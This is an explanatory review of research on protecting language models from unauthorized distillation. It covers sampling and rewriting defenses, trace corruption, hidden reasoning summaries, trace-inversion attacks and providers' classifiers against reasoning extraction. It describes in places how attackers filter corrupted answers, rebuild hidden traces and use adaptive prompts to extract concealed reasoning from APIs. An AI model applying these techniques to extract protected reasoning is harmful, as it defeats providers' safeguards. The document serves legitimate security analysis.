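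RL can only reinforce a correct answer that the student sometimes produces. If a student solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 1% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, so RL rarely has a correct answer to reinforce. If distillation raises the success rate to 2%, the student still fails nearly every time, but its chance of at least one success in 128 attempts rises to 92%. The Oxford researchers measured this chance, called pass@k for $k$ attempts. Distillation raised it more than RL did at high $k$, even where RL gave better accuracy on a single attempt.

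The researchers attribute the difference in pass@k results to what each kind of training penalizes, though they call this explanation speculative. Distillation heavily penalizes a student for giving a very low probability to something the teacher is likely to write. The student therefore spreads its probability over all the teacher's methods, including some it can't yet carry out, and makes more mistakes. RL has no such penalty, so a student that has found one method that works can ignore the others. RL therefore sharpens what the student can already do.

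### Antidistillation sampling followed by reinforcement learning

For their main test of the defense, the Oxford researchers distilled a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher into Qwen2.5-0.5B and then trained the student with RL. They used three strengths of antidistillation sampling, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value.

| Student's training before RL | Average before RL | Average after RL | Minerva Math after RL |
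|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 36.9% |
| Undefended teacher | 38.0% | 40.6% | 39.4% |
| Teacher cut by 10% | 34.9% | 40.8% | 39.3% |
| Teacher cut by 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% | 39.2% |
| Teacher cut by 86% | 13.1% | 34.3% | 31.4% |

Before RL, the defense seems to work, and at the middle strength it lowers the student's score by more than 7 points. After RL, students of the two milder versions do as well as students of the undefended teacher. Only the strongest setting has a lasting effect, but it reduces the teacher's accuracy by 86%, and no provider could sell such a model. The researchers think even a 10% loss would be too much.

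But this experiment is a weak test of the defense, because the student had almost nothing to gain from the teacher. After RL, the student that had never seen a teacher reached 40.3%, and the student of the undefended teacher reached 40.6%. The same paper reports 41.6% for another run of the undefended sequence with these two models, so the 0.3-point difference is smaller than the difference between runs. The undefended teacher clearly helped only on Minerva Math, by about 2.5 points, and the students of mildly defended teachers kept nearly all of that gain.

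The researchers repeated the test with Llama-3.2-3B, a model that gains much more from distillation, and got a different result. After RL, the student of the undefended teacher averaged 27.9%, while the students of teachers cut by 10% and 30% averaged 22.3% and 21.4%. The defense therefore still lowered the students' averages by about 6 points. Both students also finished below the 24.3% that the paper gives for RL without a teacher, which would mean that distilling from the defended model was worse than not distilling at all. That comparison may not be fair, because the earlier table gives the same 24.3% for Llama trained on easier questions.

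The researchers suggest that the Llama students may have had a worse teacher, and acknowledge that the defense can work in some cases. They did not compare it with temperature sampling at the same loss of teacher accuracy, which would have separated the two explanations. For antidistillation sampling, the general claim in the paper's title therefore rests on a small Qwen model that didn't need the teacher. The paper's tests on summarized reasoning used the Llama model and are stronger evidence for its claim about summarized reasoning.

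RL is the most compute-intensive part of training a model after pretraining, which limits attackers. The Oxford researchers lacked the resources to run it on models with more than 3 billion parameters. RL also works best on tasks where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of coding. All three studies tested only mathematics, and their tests of antidistillation sampling used students with at most 3 billion parameters. None of the studies combined the attacks. The defense survived RL at a usable strength only in the Llama students, which trained on traces that nobody had cleaned or reweighted.

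## Rewriting and corrupting answers after generation

Antidistillation sampling alters the teacher model's output during generation. A provider can also edit the text after generation, before sending it. Because the final answer already exists by then, the provider can leave it unchanged and edit only the reasoning that leads to it.

### A second model that rewrites the reasoning

Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis tested this in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, presented at the ACL conference in July 2026. They instructed another language model to rewrite each finished trace. Their main teacher was the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that Savani and colleagues defended, and their rewriter was gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model from OpenAI. The simplest instruction was to make the trace "unhelpful for knowledge distillation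 while maintaining the correct final answer". They also used rewriting to plant watermarks for detecting copying.

They then searched automatically for a better instruction, using a third model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to propose new ones over five rounds, guided by the scores of earlier ones. To score an instruction, the researchers applied it to 100 traces from GSM8K, trained three small proxy students on the results, and measured how much worse they performed than students trained on the original traces. The winning instruction tells the rewriter to use "an esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon" and doesn't mention distillation.

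The table gives GSM8K accuracies under the winning instruction, with Llama-3.2-3B as the student.

| Teacher | Rewriter | Teacher, original | Teacher, rewritten | Student, original traces | Student, rewritten traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 120B | 88.8% | 91.6% | 57.7% | 8.6% |
| 7B | 20B | 88.8% | 89.3% | 57.7% | 23.6% |
| 7B | 7B | 88.8% | 88.1% | 57.7% | 30.2% |
| 120B | 120B | 93.5% | 93.3% | 54.5% | 19.9% |

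Antidistillation sampling never lowered a student's score this much without also lowering the teacher's. In the first row, the teacher's score rises because the rewriter corrects some of its mistakes. But the rewriter, a 120-billion-parameter model, scores 93.5% by itself, so customers are partly getting a better model's answers. A provider usually wants to protect its best model and has no stronger model to correct it. The last row is therefore the better guide, and there the teacher gains nothing and the student loses 35 points instead of 49.

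The researchers also tested two adaptive students. One paraphrased the rewritten traces before training, and the other used a training method that gives more weight to the most informative steps. Both performed worse than a student trained directly on the rewritten traces.

### How much reasoning survives the rewrite

Allouah and colleagues offer a simple explanation for results this strong. They found that the median length of the 5,231 rewritten GSM8K traces released by the Washington University researchers had fallen from 240 words to 2, and about 72% of the rewrites had five words or fewer. On these problems, the rewriter had mostly deleted the reasoning, leaving the customer little more than the answer.

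Two of the original experiments fit this explanation. In the first, the researchers trained students on final answers alone, to check that an attacker couldn't get around the defense by discarding the traces. Llama-3.2-3B scored 5.2% on GSM8K when trained on answers alone and 8.6% when trained on the rewritten traces. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 6.1% on answers alone and 13.6% on the rewritten traces, compared with 74.9% on the original traces. The attacker gains nothing by discarding the rewritten traces, but only because they teach the student little more than the answers alone do.

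In the second, they skipped the rewriter and told the teacher to solve each problem in esoteric technical language. Students of this teacher performed within 3% of students trained on ordinary traces. The researchers conclude that it works better to write good reasoning first and degrade it afterwards. Judging by the word counts, a simpler explanation may be that a teacher solving a problem must write out the steps, however obscure its vocabulary, while a rewriter that already has the answer can leave them out.

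The objection is weaker for MATH. Allouah and colleagues counted words only in the GSM8K release. The Washington University researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a Google model, grade 150 MATH traces from 1 to 5 for coherence, naturalness and readability, and the rewritten traces averaged 3.83 against 4.01 for the originals. Two-word traces would hardly have scored that well on coherence. Yet Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 44.2% to 13.7% on MATH, close to the 10.4% it reached on answers alone, so rewriting may do something besides deleting text. Counting the steps left in the MATH traces would help settle this.

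Other methods are designed to keep more of the content. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) removes the teacher's self-talk, which contains little reasoning but is hard for students to predict, and puts each intermediate conclusion before the step that supports it. The Washington University researchers, who proposed a rival method, describe the reformulation's effect on students as limited. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) also edits finished traces, complicating the presentation to draw the student's attention away from the core argument.

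### Replacing tokens one by one

The Washington University researchers also tried editing traces by calculation instead of by instruction. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. With a proxy student, the provider can compute how the student's loss would change if one of those numbers moved slightly, and then push every embedding $\mathbf e_t$ in the direction that raises the loss:

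$$\mathbf e_t\leftarrow\Pi_\epsilon\big(\mathbf e_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\mathbf e_t}\mathcal L)\big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is 0.08, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ keeps every number within 0.25 of its starting value. After ten steps, the provider replaces each token with the one whose embedding is nearest to the new position, leaving the final answer unchanged.

Ideally, $\mathcal L$ would be the proxy's loss on test questions after it has trained on the edited trace. Computing that gradient takes second derivatives, because changing the text changes a training step, which in turn changes the test loss. A version that takes less computation uses the proxy's loss on the trace itself, assuming that text the proxy predicts poorly is also hard to learn from.

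Another version swaps one token at a time. It estimates the effect of replacing token $t$ with token $w$ as

$$\Delta\mathcal L\approx(\mathbf e_w-\mathbf e_t)\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf e_t}\mathcal L$$

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the gradient is $(2,-1)$ and the current token is at $(0.5,0.5)$. A replacement at $(0.9,0.1)$ would raise the loss by about 1.2, while one at $(0.2,0.9)$ would lower it by 1.0, so the provider picks the first. The researchers made 30 such swaps per trace, which had little effect on student models. The embedding method changed more than 100 tokens in an average GSM8K trace and worked better, but both prompted rewrites were clearly more effective. The researchers did not establish why. One possible reason is that a trace with 100 altered tokens still contains most of its steps.

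### Deleting the sentences that steer the reasoning

A defense that damages text visibly invites the attacker to filter it, as the cleaning script did with antidistillation sampling. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, therefore make detection part of the problem:

$$\max_{\tilde D\in\mathcal B}\ \min_{\mathcal A\in\mathcal F}\ \mathbb E_x\big[\mathcal L(\mathcal A(\tilde D);x)\big]$$

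The provider chooses defended traces $\tilde D$ to make the student's loss $\mathcal L$ large, and the attacker chooses a training procedure $\mathcal A$, including any cleaning, to make that loss small. The provider must choose $\tilde D$ from $\mathcal B$, which can exclude traces that a given detector would flag.

Their method, thought anchor removal (TARS), looks for a few sentences that matter much more than the rest. Earlier research on reasoning models had found such "thought anchors", many of which are plans or second thoughts, such as "Wait, I made a mistake", that determine what the model does next. Hartman and colleagues find them using the teacher's attention heads, the components that let a model refer back to earlier text. Most heads spread their attention widely, but some focus repeatedly on a handful of sentences. The researchers pick the 32 heads that do this most and score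 each sentence by the attention it gets through those heads from text more than four sentences later.

TARS then sorts the sentences into groups by keyword and deletes up to $k$ of them. It deletes expressions of uncertainty first, then plans and self-checks, starting with the highest-scoring sentences in each group. It never deletes the problem statement or the final answer. The method needs no proxy student and only one extra pass of the teacher over each trace.

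Sentences that express doubt or flag a mistake are attractive targets for deletion because, in principle, a reader can follow the calculations without them. But a customer who reads a trace to judge how far to trust it needs to see those doubts. If the teacher's trace contains an error, then "Wait, I made a mistake" and a new calculation, deleting that sentence leaves two contradictory calculations with no indication of which one is the correction.

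### What a detector would notice

Hartman and colleagues compared the defended traces with undefended ones using five measures. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, here Llama 3 8B, predicts a text. A second measure compares the short word sequences in the two traces, with 0 meaning identical wording, and a third compares numerical summaries of their meaning. The other two are the change in length and a grade from 1 to 5 assigned by Qwen3 8B. The table gives results on MATH for the same 7-billion-parameter teacher.

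| Defense | Perplexity, relative to undefended | Wording distance | Meaning distance | Change in tokens | Model's grade | Teacher accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | – | – | – | 4.62 | 54.7% |
| Antidistillation sampling, $\lambda=0.08$ | 1.02 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 315 | 4.44 | 53.8% |
| Antidistillation sampling, $\lambda=0.11$ | 1.07 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 384 | 4.01 | 49.2% |
| TARS, $k=5$ | 1.24 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 142 | 4.34 | 54.7% |
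| TARS, $k=10$ | 1.46 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 289 | 4.05 | 54.7% |
| TARS, $k=30$ | 2.75 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 690 | 2.56 | 54.7% |

TARS does well on distance from the undefended trace in wording and meaning, but an attacker can't compute those distances without that trace. Perplexity and a model's grade require only the defended text. TARS looks worse than antidistillation sampling on perplexity, and the two are about level on the grade.

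A trace can have low perplexity and still look abnormal, because the loops of repeated words in antidistillation sampling's output are very predictable. At $\lambda=0.11$, Hartman and colleagues found that 41% of its tokens were repetition and that 60% of its traces had degenerated into such loops, compared with 1% of undefended traces and 0.7% with TARS. A simple script can find these loops but can't search for a missing sentence.

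TARS can delete fewer sentences on easy problems before the grade drops, because their traces are short. On GSM8K, the grade fell from 4.89 to 3.12 when TARS deleted 10 sentences and to 1.73 when it deleted 15.

Hartman and colleagues also prove a limit on how detectable the cuts are. They assume that each token depends only on the $m$ tokens before it and always has a probability of at least $\gamma$. If the cuts don't depend on the text, the KL divergence between cut and uncut text is at most $km\ln(1/\gamma)$, where $k$ is the number of separate cuts. The length of each cut doesn't matter, because a cut disturbs only the next $m$ tokens. If the cuts depend on the text, as they do in TARS, the bound has an additional term. The bound is too loose to assure a provider that the cuts are hard to detect. With ten cuts, $m=100$ and $\gamma=10^{-6}$, it is about 13,800, and a detector could tell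 the two kinds of text apart almost perfectly at a much smaller divergence.

On MATH and GSM8K, students generally got worse as TARS deleted more sentences, and deleting random sentences did much less harm. On MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, it didn't hurt students. Neither defense did much to Llama-3.2-1B on MATH, probably because that student learned little anyway.

The researchers also tested an attacker who asks every question four times, discards wrong answers and keeps the longest correct reply, which is probably the one TARS damaged least. With Gemma 3 1B as the student, this left accuracy at 11.9%. Asking again doesn't help against TARS because it removes ten sentences from every reply. The same attack raised the student's accuracy under antidistillation sampling from 7.9% to 11.0%, which is still about a point lower than under TARS. Each figure comes from a single training run.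 The researchers did not test an attacker who uses another language model to fill the gaps.

### Nine defenses side by side

These studies used different settings, which makes their defenses hard to compare. Jiang's DistillGuard tests nine simple defenses under the same conditions. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, answered 3,000 competition mathematics problems, 3,000 Python programming tasks and 4,000 open-ended requests with its reasoning mode switched off. Jiang stored these answers, applied each defense to the same set, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each resulting set.

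For paraphrasing, a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote every answer at one of three strengths, from light changes to complete freedom to reorganize. For corruption, the teacher replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers with wrong ones it had written on request in its usual style. The last three defenses limited what the API returned by stripping the reasoning or by cutting answers off after 512 or 1,024 tokens.

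The tests were 500 problems from MATH, 164 Python tasks from HumanEval+, and MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations in which a model grades the answers from 1 to 10. The last three columns give the DC ratio from the first section, which measures harm to customers, as a percentage. Without a defense, the teacher scored 78.4% on MATH, 98.8% on HumanEval+ and 8.44 on MT-Bench.

| Defense | Student, math | Student, code | Student, conversation | Teacher's loss, math | Teacher's loss, code | Teacher's loss, conversation |
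|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – | – | – |
| Paraphrase, light | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | about 0% | 9.3% | 0.0% |
| Paraphrase, medium | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 0.0% | 9.9% | 0.3% |
| Paraphrase, full | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.9% | 11.7% | 1.5% |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 3.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 12.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
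| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 23.5% | 1.2% | 4.6% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 83.9% | 7.4% | 2.1% |
| Limit of 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Limit of 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Only one of the 27 student scores fell substantially, the mathematics score after Jiang removed the reasoning from the teacher's answers. As the first section described, this also severely lowered the teacher's own mathematics score, a loss that few customers would accept. Jiang adds that the student scored lower than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did before distillation, presumably because it had learned to skip the steps.

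Jiang removed the reasoning by stripping out explanations and comments, but this did not lower the code score because the remaining function still contained the whole method.

Most of the other differences are small enough to be due to chance. With 500 problems, a score near 67% can easily vary by 2 points either way, and the gap between 91.5% and 93.9% on HumanEval+ is four tasks.

Truncation most affects customers whose questions need long answers. The 512-token limit lowered the teacher's mathematics score by 13%, because a long solution states its answer at the end. The student's score fell by only 5%, because the student could still learn from the steps in truncated answers.

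### Why a paraphrase teaches as much as the original

A student trained on the fully paraphrased answers scored 69.4% on mathematics, slightly above the 67.8% for a student trained on undefended answers. Jiang's explanation is that a paraphrase that stays correct and keeps the meaning also keeps what the student learns from. The student's loss depends on the exact words, but the sequence of steps is what it applies to new problems, and paraphrasing preserves that sequence. For the same reason, answers from the teacher that wrote in esoteric language remained almost as useful for training.

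Jiang presents this as an observation from one experiment, and the setup favored the attacker. The teacher and student come from the same model family, and the paraphraser was a copy of the student, so it may even have put the teacher's answers into wording that was easy for the student to learn. The same model also graded the conversations, which could explain why the student trained on the most heavily paraphrased answers got the highest grade. A paraphraser from another developer might do a little more damage.

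The paraphrasing did not protect the model, and it broke some of the code customers received. The paraphraser renamed variables and rearranged logic, and at full strength it lowered the share of the teacher's programs that passed from 98.8% to about 87%. The student trained on those programs had a pass rate of 90.2%, higher than that of the code customers received.

### Who can remove the wrong answers

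Corrupting 30% of the answers deprived customers of almost a quarter of their correct mathematics answers but lowered the student's score by only 1.2 percentage points. The student was already good at mathematics and still trained on thousands of correct solutions, and a solution that goes wrong at the end may contain many sound steps.

The student's coding ability probably held up because few of the programs it trained on were actually wrong, so the code result shows less than it seems to. If 30% of the programs had been wrong, the teacher's score on HumanEval+ should have fallen by about 30%, but it fell by 1.2%. Jiang notes that programs the teacher intended to be wrong often still passed the tests.

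Conversation was the only area where corruption consistently hurt the student, but the drop in its grade was not closely proportional to the share of wrong answers. The grade fell by 0.36 with 5% wrong answers and by only another 0.21 when the share rose to 30%.

All these students were passive. An adaptive attacker can filter out wrong answers with a solver or by running the code. Where no checker exists, the attacker can ask each question several times and take a vote, because correct answers agree with each other and invented ones usually don't. Suppose the API corrupts 30% of its replies at random and the wrong answers never coincide. An attacker who asks five times and keeps any answer that appears at least twice recovers the correct answer for 97% of the questions the teacher can solve. This takes 50,000 calls for 10,000 questions. Jiang mentions both attacks but tested neither.

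The provider could defeat the voting by choosing certain questions and giving the same wrong answer every time they are asked, but the attacker could then reword the questions. Voting also fails for essays and advice, where even good replies differ from each other. Corruption hurt the student most on this kind of output.

Paying customers are in a worse position than the attacker because they usually need one particular answer to be right, while the attacker needs good answers on average over thousands of questions. Jiang's wrong answers are also meant to be hard to spot. With 30% corruption, a customer who sent the teacher MATH problems would get correct answers to 60% of them instead of 78%, with the extra errors unmarked. If the provider always gave the same wrong answer to a question in order to defeat voting, a customer could not catch the error by asking again.

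## Hidden and summarized reasoning in commercial APIs

A provider can withhold a reasoning trace instead of damaging it, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do. Their reasoning models write the trace separately from the final answer, so the APIs can return the answer unchanged and replace the trace with a short summary. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) cites documentation in which all three companies described this arrangement by December 2025. Withholding the trace avoids the problem that Jiang ran into, where stripping the reasoning out of finished answers also ruined many of the answers.

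### Why providers hide the trace

OpenAI protects its models' reasoning traces because they can contain information that the final answer leaves out, which makes them especially valuable as training data. Anthropic gives the same reason in a post quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, calling transcripts of Claude's reasoning "the most valuable kind of data" for a company that wants to train a smaller model on millions of replies. The Frontier Model Forum also lists written-out reasoning as a prime target. Google objects to distillation on much the same grounds as OpenAI and Anthropic.

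Providers have other reasons to hide a trace, which may repeat confidential instructions from the company that built the product or private details from the customer's files. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* cites a report that summaries keep models from leaking memorized passwords and API keys. Zhang and colleagues say it is unknown whether any provider designed its summaries specifically to prevent distillation.

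### What customers see instead

The Oxford researchers compared reasoning summaries from three smaller commercial models and found Claude's the most concise, GPT-5 mini's the most verbose, and Gemini's full of humanlike remarks and double-checking.

Zhang and colleagues measured the reasoning summaries from GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model from March 2026. The median summary had about 592 tokens, and the full reasoning trace was typically 4.2 times as long. They could infer the length of the hidden traces because OpenAI's API reports how many reasoning tokens it bills for. At $4.50 per million tokens, a customer pays about a cent for roughly 2,500 tokens of reasoning and sees a summary of about 600. For some questions, the API returned no summary.

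One of their examples shows how little a summary can contain. The problem is to find the number $k$ that makes $ka+b$ parallel to $a-3b$, where $a=(1,2)$ and $b=(-3,2)$. GPT-5.4 mini's summary lists four steps without carrying any of them out, and it garbles the first as computing "k as a + b". The final answer gives the whole calculation and the result, $k=-1/3$. On a problem like this, a student could learn more from the answer than from the summary, and the provider has mostly hidden the hesitation and checking along the way.

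### How a conversation continues

A model often needs its earlier reasoning in a later request. Suppose a customer's program asks a model why a website is slow. The model generates 3,000 tokens of reasoning, then ends its reply with an instruction for the program to run a test. The program sends the result in a new request. Without those 3,000 tokens, the model would have a record of the instruction but not of what the test was expected to show.

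The provider can store the model's reasoning between requests or have the customer store it. In the second case, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains, the API returns the reasoning as an encrypted block that the customer can't read. The customer's program sends the block back with the next request, and the provider decrypts it so that the model can continue where it left off. In 2026, researchers recovered hidden reasoning in readable form from the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the providers blocked those methods after the researchers reported them.

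### What the exact trace adds

Hiding a reasoning trace prevents copying only to the extent that a student model would learn more from the trace than from what the API still returns. OpenAI tested this for cybersecurity skills in an internal study that it described in November 2026.

Every training run started from the same pretrained student. The training data came from a teacher's work on coding and defensive cybersecurity tasks. One student trained on the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool exchanges that a customer would normally see. Another had the teacher's exact reasoning traces. OpenAI trained the students with supervised fine-tuning, then a small amount of RL.

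OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, a Spanish news report, gives the most complete account of the results. After fine-tuning, the student trained on the exact traces usually did better than the one trained on the visible outputs. After RL, it did better only at the largest inference budget tested, which allowed the most computation per task, and the other student did better at smaller budgets.

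One possible explanation is that a student trained on full traces learns to reason at length, which helps only if it has room to finish. OpenAI concludes that protecting the traces can limit the transfer of dangerous cyber skills. That conclusion is fair for attackers with plenty of computing power, which anyone able to distill a frontier model may well have. But at smaller budgets, hiding the traces did not weaken the attacker's finished model.

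Some accounts of the study leave out this reversal. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, a developer's critique of the policy, says the students with exact traces were ahead after both stages of training. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that their advantage "persisted at higher inference budgets" but doesn't mention the lower ones.

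### Rebuilding a trace from its summary

An attacker can use even a weak model to turn a summary and an answer back into something like a full trace before training on it. This works because writing out a solution from a list of the useful steps is much easier than finding one from scratch. The result may differ from the hidden trace, but it only has to be good enough to train a student model.

The Oxford researchers first tested this on a teacher whose full reasoning traces they could see, Qwen2.5-14B trained with RL to solve math problems. A smaller Qwen model summarized the traces, describing each step in words and keeping the key results but omitting the derivations. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model without RL training, then expanded the summaries into full traces. The student was the base version of the same Llama model, before instruction training.

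After distillation alone, the student trained on the rebuilt traces did worse than one trained on the originals. Stopping there would have made summaries look like a working defense. After RL, both students performed almost equally on the two harder benchmarks, Minerva Math and MATH500, and clearly beat a student that had never learned from the teacher. However, the rebuilt traces sometimes caused the student to lose more of its ability on the easy problems of GSM8K.

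The researchers then repeated the test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, using the summaries that the APIs return to everyone. They also had the complete hidden traces from the Claude and GPT models, because a disclosed extraction method still worked on those two. After RL, students trained on the rebuilt traces again performed about as well as students trained on the complete ones. The researchers had no complete traces from Gemini, but they expect the same result there.

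This agrees with OpenAI's study more than the two conclusions suggest. In both, the exact traces gave a clear advantage after fine-tuning, and RL removed most of it. They differ on whether any advantage remains at the top end, and the Oxford tests were poorly suited to settle this. Every student model in those tests had 3 billion parameters, and a model that small may be unable to use whatever a full trace contains beyond its summary. The tests also covered only mathematics, whereas OpenAI measured cybersecurity skills. Part of the gain from rebuilt traces may also have come from the expander, which, unlike the student, had already learned to follow instructions.

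The researchers also avoided the providers' most capable models, partly for safety reasons. An attacker trying to copy one of those models would use a student with far more parameters. It is still unknown whether a summary of a frontier model's reasoning on a very hard problem omits something a large student could use.

### How much the summary gives away

In a method called trace inversion, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to write a plausible reasoning trace from a question and answer, with or without a summary of the reasoning. They trained it on questions, answers and traces from a surrogate, an open model whose reasoning is visible. They then applied the inversion model to another model's answers and trained a student on the traces it wrote.

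They first used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. R1 is an open model that shows its reasoning, so the researchers could hide its traces, rebuild them and compare the two. The surrogate was a 1.5-billion-parameter model, far weaker than R1. The rebuilt traces averaged 4,972 tokens, compared with 6,131 for the real ones, and shared about half their words with them. When the researchers asked an untrained model to write out the reasoning, it produced fewer than 1,000 tokens.

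The table gives the accuracy of two students, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, after training on 10,000 of R1's answers in different forms. JEEBench is a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems.

| Student trained on | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% | 42.1% | 16.6% |
| Answers | 61.0% | 21.6% | 44.0% | 17.2% |
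| Answers and summaries | 63.0% | 24.0% | 45.8% | 18.2% |
| Traces rebuilt from answers | 66.4% | 29.7% | 44.8% | 16.3% |
| Traces rebuilt from answers and summaries | 71.8% | 36.3% | 50.2% | 24.2% |
| R1's real traces | 72.2% | 43.7% | 59.6% | 23.8% |

Qwen was already good at MATH500 and had little room to improve, so the other three columns are more useful. R1's real traces raised Qwen's JEEBench score by 15.4 points. Traces rebuilt with summaries raised it by 8.0, and traces rebuilt from answers alone by only 1.4. Llama's MATH500 scores follow the same pattern, with gains of 17.5, 8.1 and 2.7 points. On JEEBench, Llama gained as much from traces rebuilt with summaries as from the real ones, but nothing from traces rebuilt from answers alone.

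Against an attacker with a weak surrogate, hiding both the trace and the summary protected R1's reasoning quite well. Publishing the summary restored about half of what the attacker had lost, and sometimes all of it. Zhang and colleagues stress that inversion still works without summaries, and it does beat training on bare answers in most of these comparisons. But training on bare answers leaves Qwen worse than it started, so the comparison with the untuned student better shows what the attacker gains.

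Zhang and colleagues did not train these students with RL afterwards. The Oxford results suggest that doing so might have closed more of the gap.

### Results against GPT-5.4 mini

The test on a commercial model is closer to a real attack, because nobody outside OpenAI could see GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning. Zhang and colleagues used two surrogates, the weak 1.5-billion-parameter model and R1. R1 is about as good as the target, scoring 91.6% on MATH500 against GPT-5.4 mini's 91.4%. They collected 10,000 answers with summaries.

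| Student trained on | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% | 42.1% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% | 16.4% | 5.5% |
| The weak surrogate's own traces | 63.2% | 19.7% | 48.8% | 11.3% |
| Traces rebuilt with the weak surrogate | 73.2% | 31.6% | 48.3% | 16.8% |
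| R1's own traces | 72.2% | 43.7% | 59.6% | 23.8% |
| Traces rebuilt with R1 | 76.0% | 43.7% | 52.4% | 19.9% |

Zhang and colleagues highlight that Llama scored 52.4% on MATH500 after the attack, compared with 16.4% after training on answers and summaries. Llama scored 42.1% before any training, so the attack raised its score by about 10 points. An attacker who had R1 could also have trained on R1's own traces and reached 59.6% without querying OpenAI. With the weak surrogate, where the attacker does need GPT-5.4 mini, the rebuilt traces raised Qwen's scores by 2 and 3 points over the untuned model. Llama gained 6 points on MATH500, but it gained slightly more from the weak surrogate's own traces. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, no student trained on GPT-5.4 mini's outputs beat its own untuned score.

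These gains are modest and are weaker evidence against hidden reasoning as a defense than the paper's abstract implies. They would probably grow with more data. With R1 as the surrogate, Qwen's MATH500 score rose from 67.0% with 5,000 queries to 80.8% with 15,000. The researchers paid $173 for their 10,000 answers, so a million would cost about $17,000 at that price, which is very little for a company that trains language models. They expect the method to help most when the teacher is much stronger than any surrogate available to the attacker. Someone copying a frontier model would be in that situation, but neither test fully reproduces it.

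The students that trained directly on answers and summaries did much worse afterward, with Qwen falling from 28.3% to 1.6% on JEEBench. Qwen may have learned to write a brief recap instead of working the problem out, and a recap without calculations rarely solves problems this hard. Training on summaries doesn't always fail like this. Passive students trained on summaries from commercial models, without any rebuilding of the reasoning, still gained a meaningful amount of ability in experiments by Allouah and colleagues, who warn against assuming that summaries alone remove the risk of distillation.

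### The providers' safeguards and their figures

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported much stronger protection for hidden traces, based on their own measurements of their own systems.

OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for their reasoning but still explain their answers. Classifiers check incoming requests for extraction attempts and outgoing text for leaks, including the data that a model passes to outside tools. Starting with GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, the API also ties encrypted reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone rewrites an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed. Older models with weaker protections can also no longer read the encrypted reasoning.

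OpenAI tested these measures with automated attacks that adapted to the system's responses. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning from the current request, OKDIARIO reports that the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Six models generated the attacks, which makes the test more demanding than a fixed list of prompts. A person who spends weeks on one system may still find something the automated attacks missed.

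Anthropic has taken similar measures. According to KultureGeek's French report *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, new API accounts can no longer change some of the earlier context with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Older models can't read reasoning traces from recent ones, and with Claude Sonnet 5.5 only the organization that made a request can reuse its reasoning. Anthropic also uses two classifiers to look for extraction attempts, closes accounts, and charges for some blocked requests.

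The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report, quotes Anthropic's claim that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. Anthropic estimates that the safeguards block less than 0.1% of legitimate requests. KultureGeek notes that nobody has independently audited these results and that attackers may have moved to other providers. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, so the token figure would leave out any method its classifiers miss.

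The effect of a false positive rate below 0.1% depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an extraction attempt and the classifiers catch every one. Out of a million requests, they would correctly block 100 and, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, also block about 1,000 legitimate ones. About ten of every eleven blocked requests would then be legitimate. The true rate may be much lower than Anthropic's upper limit, and attacks may be more common than this, but customers billed for blocked requests have reason to want the actual figures.

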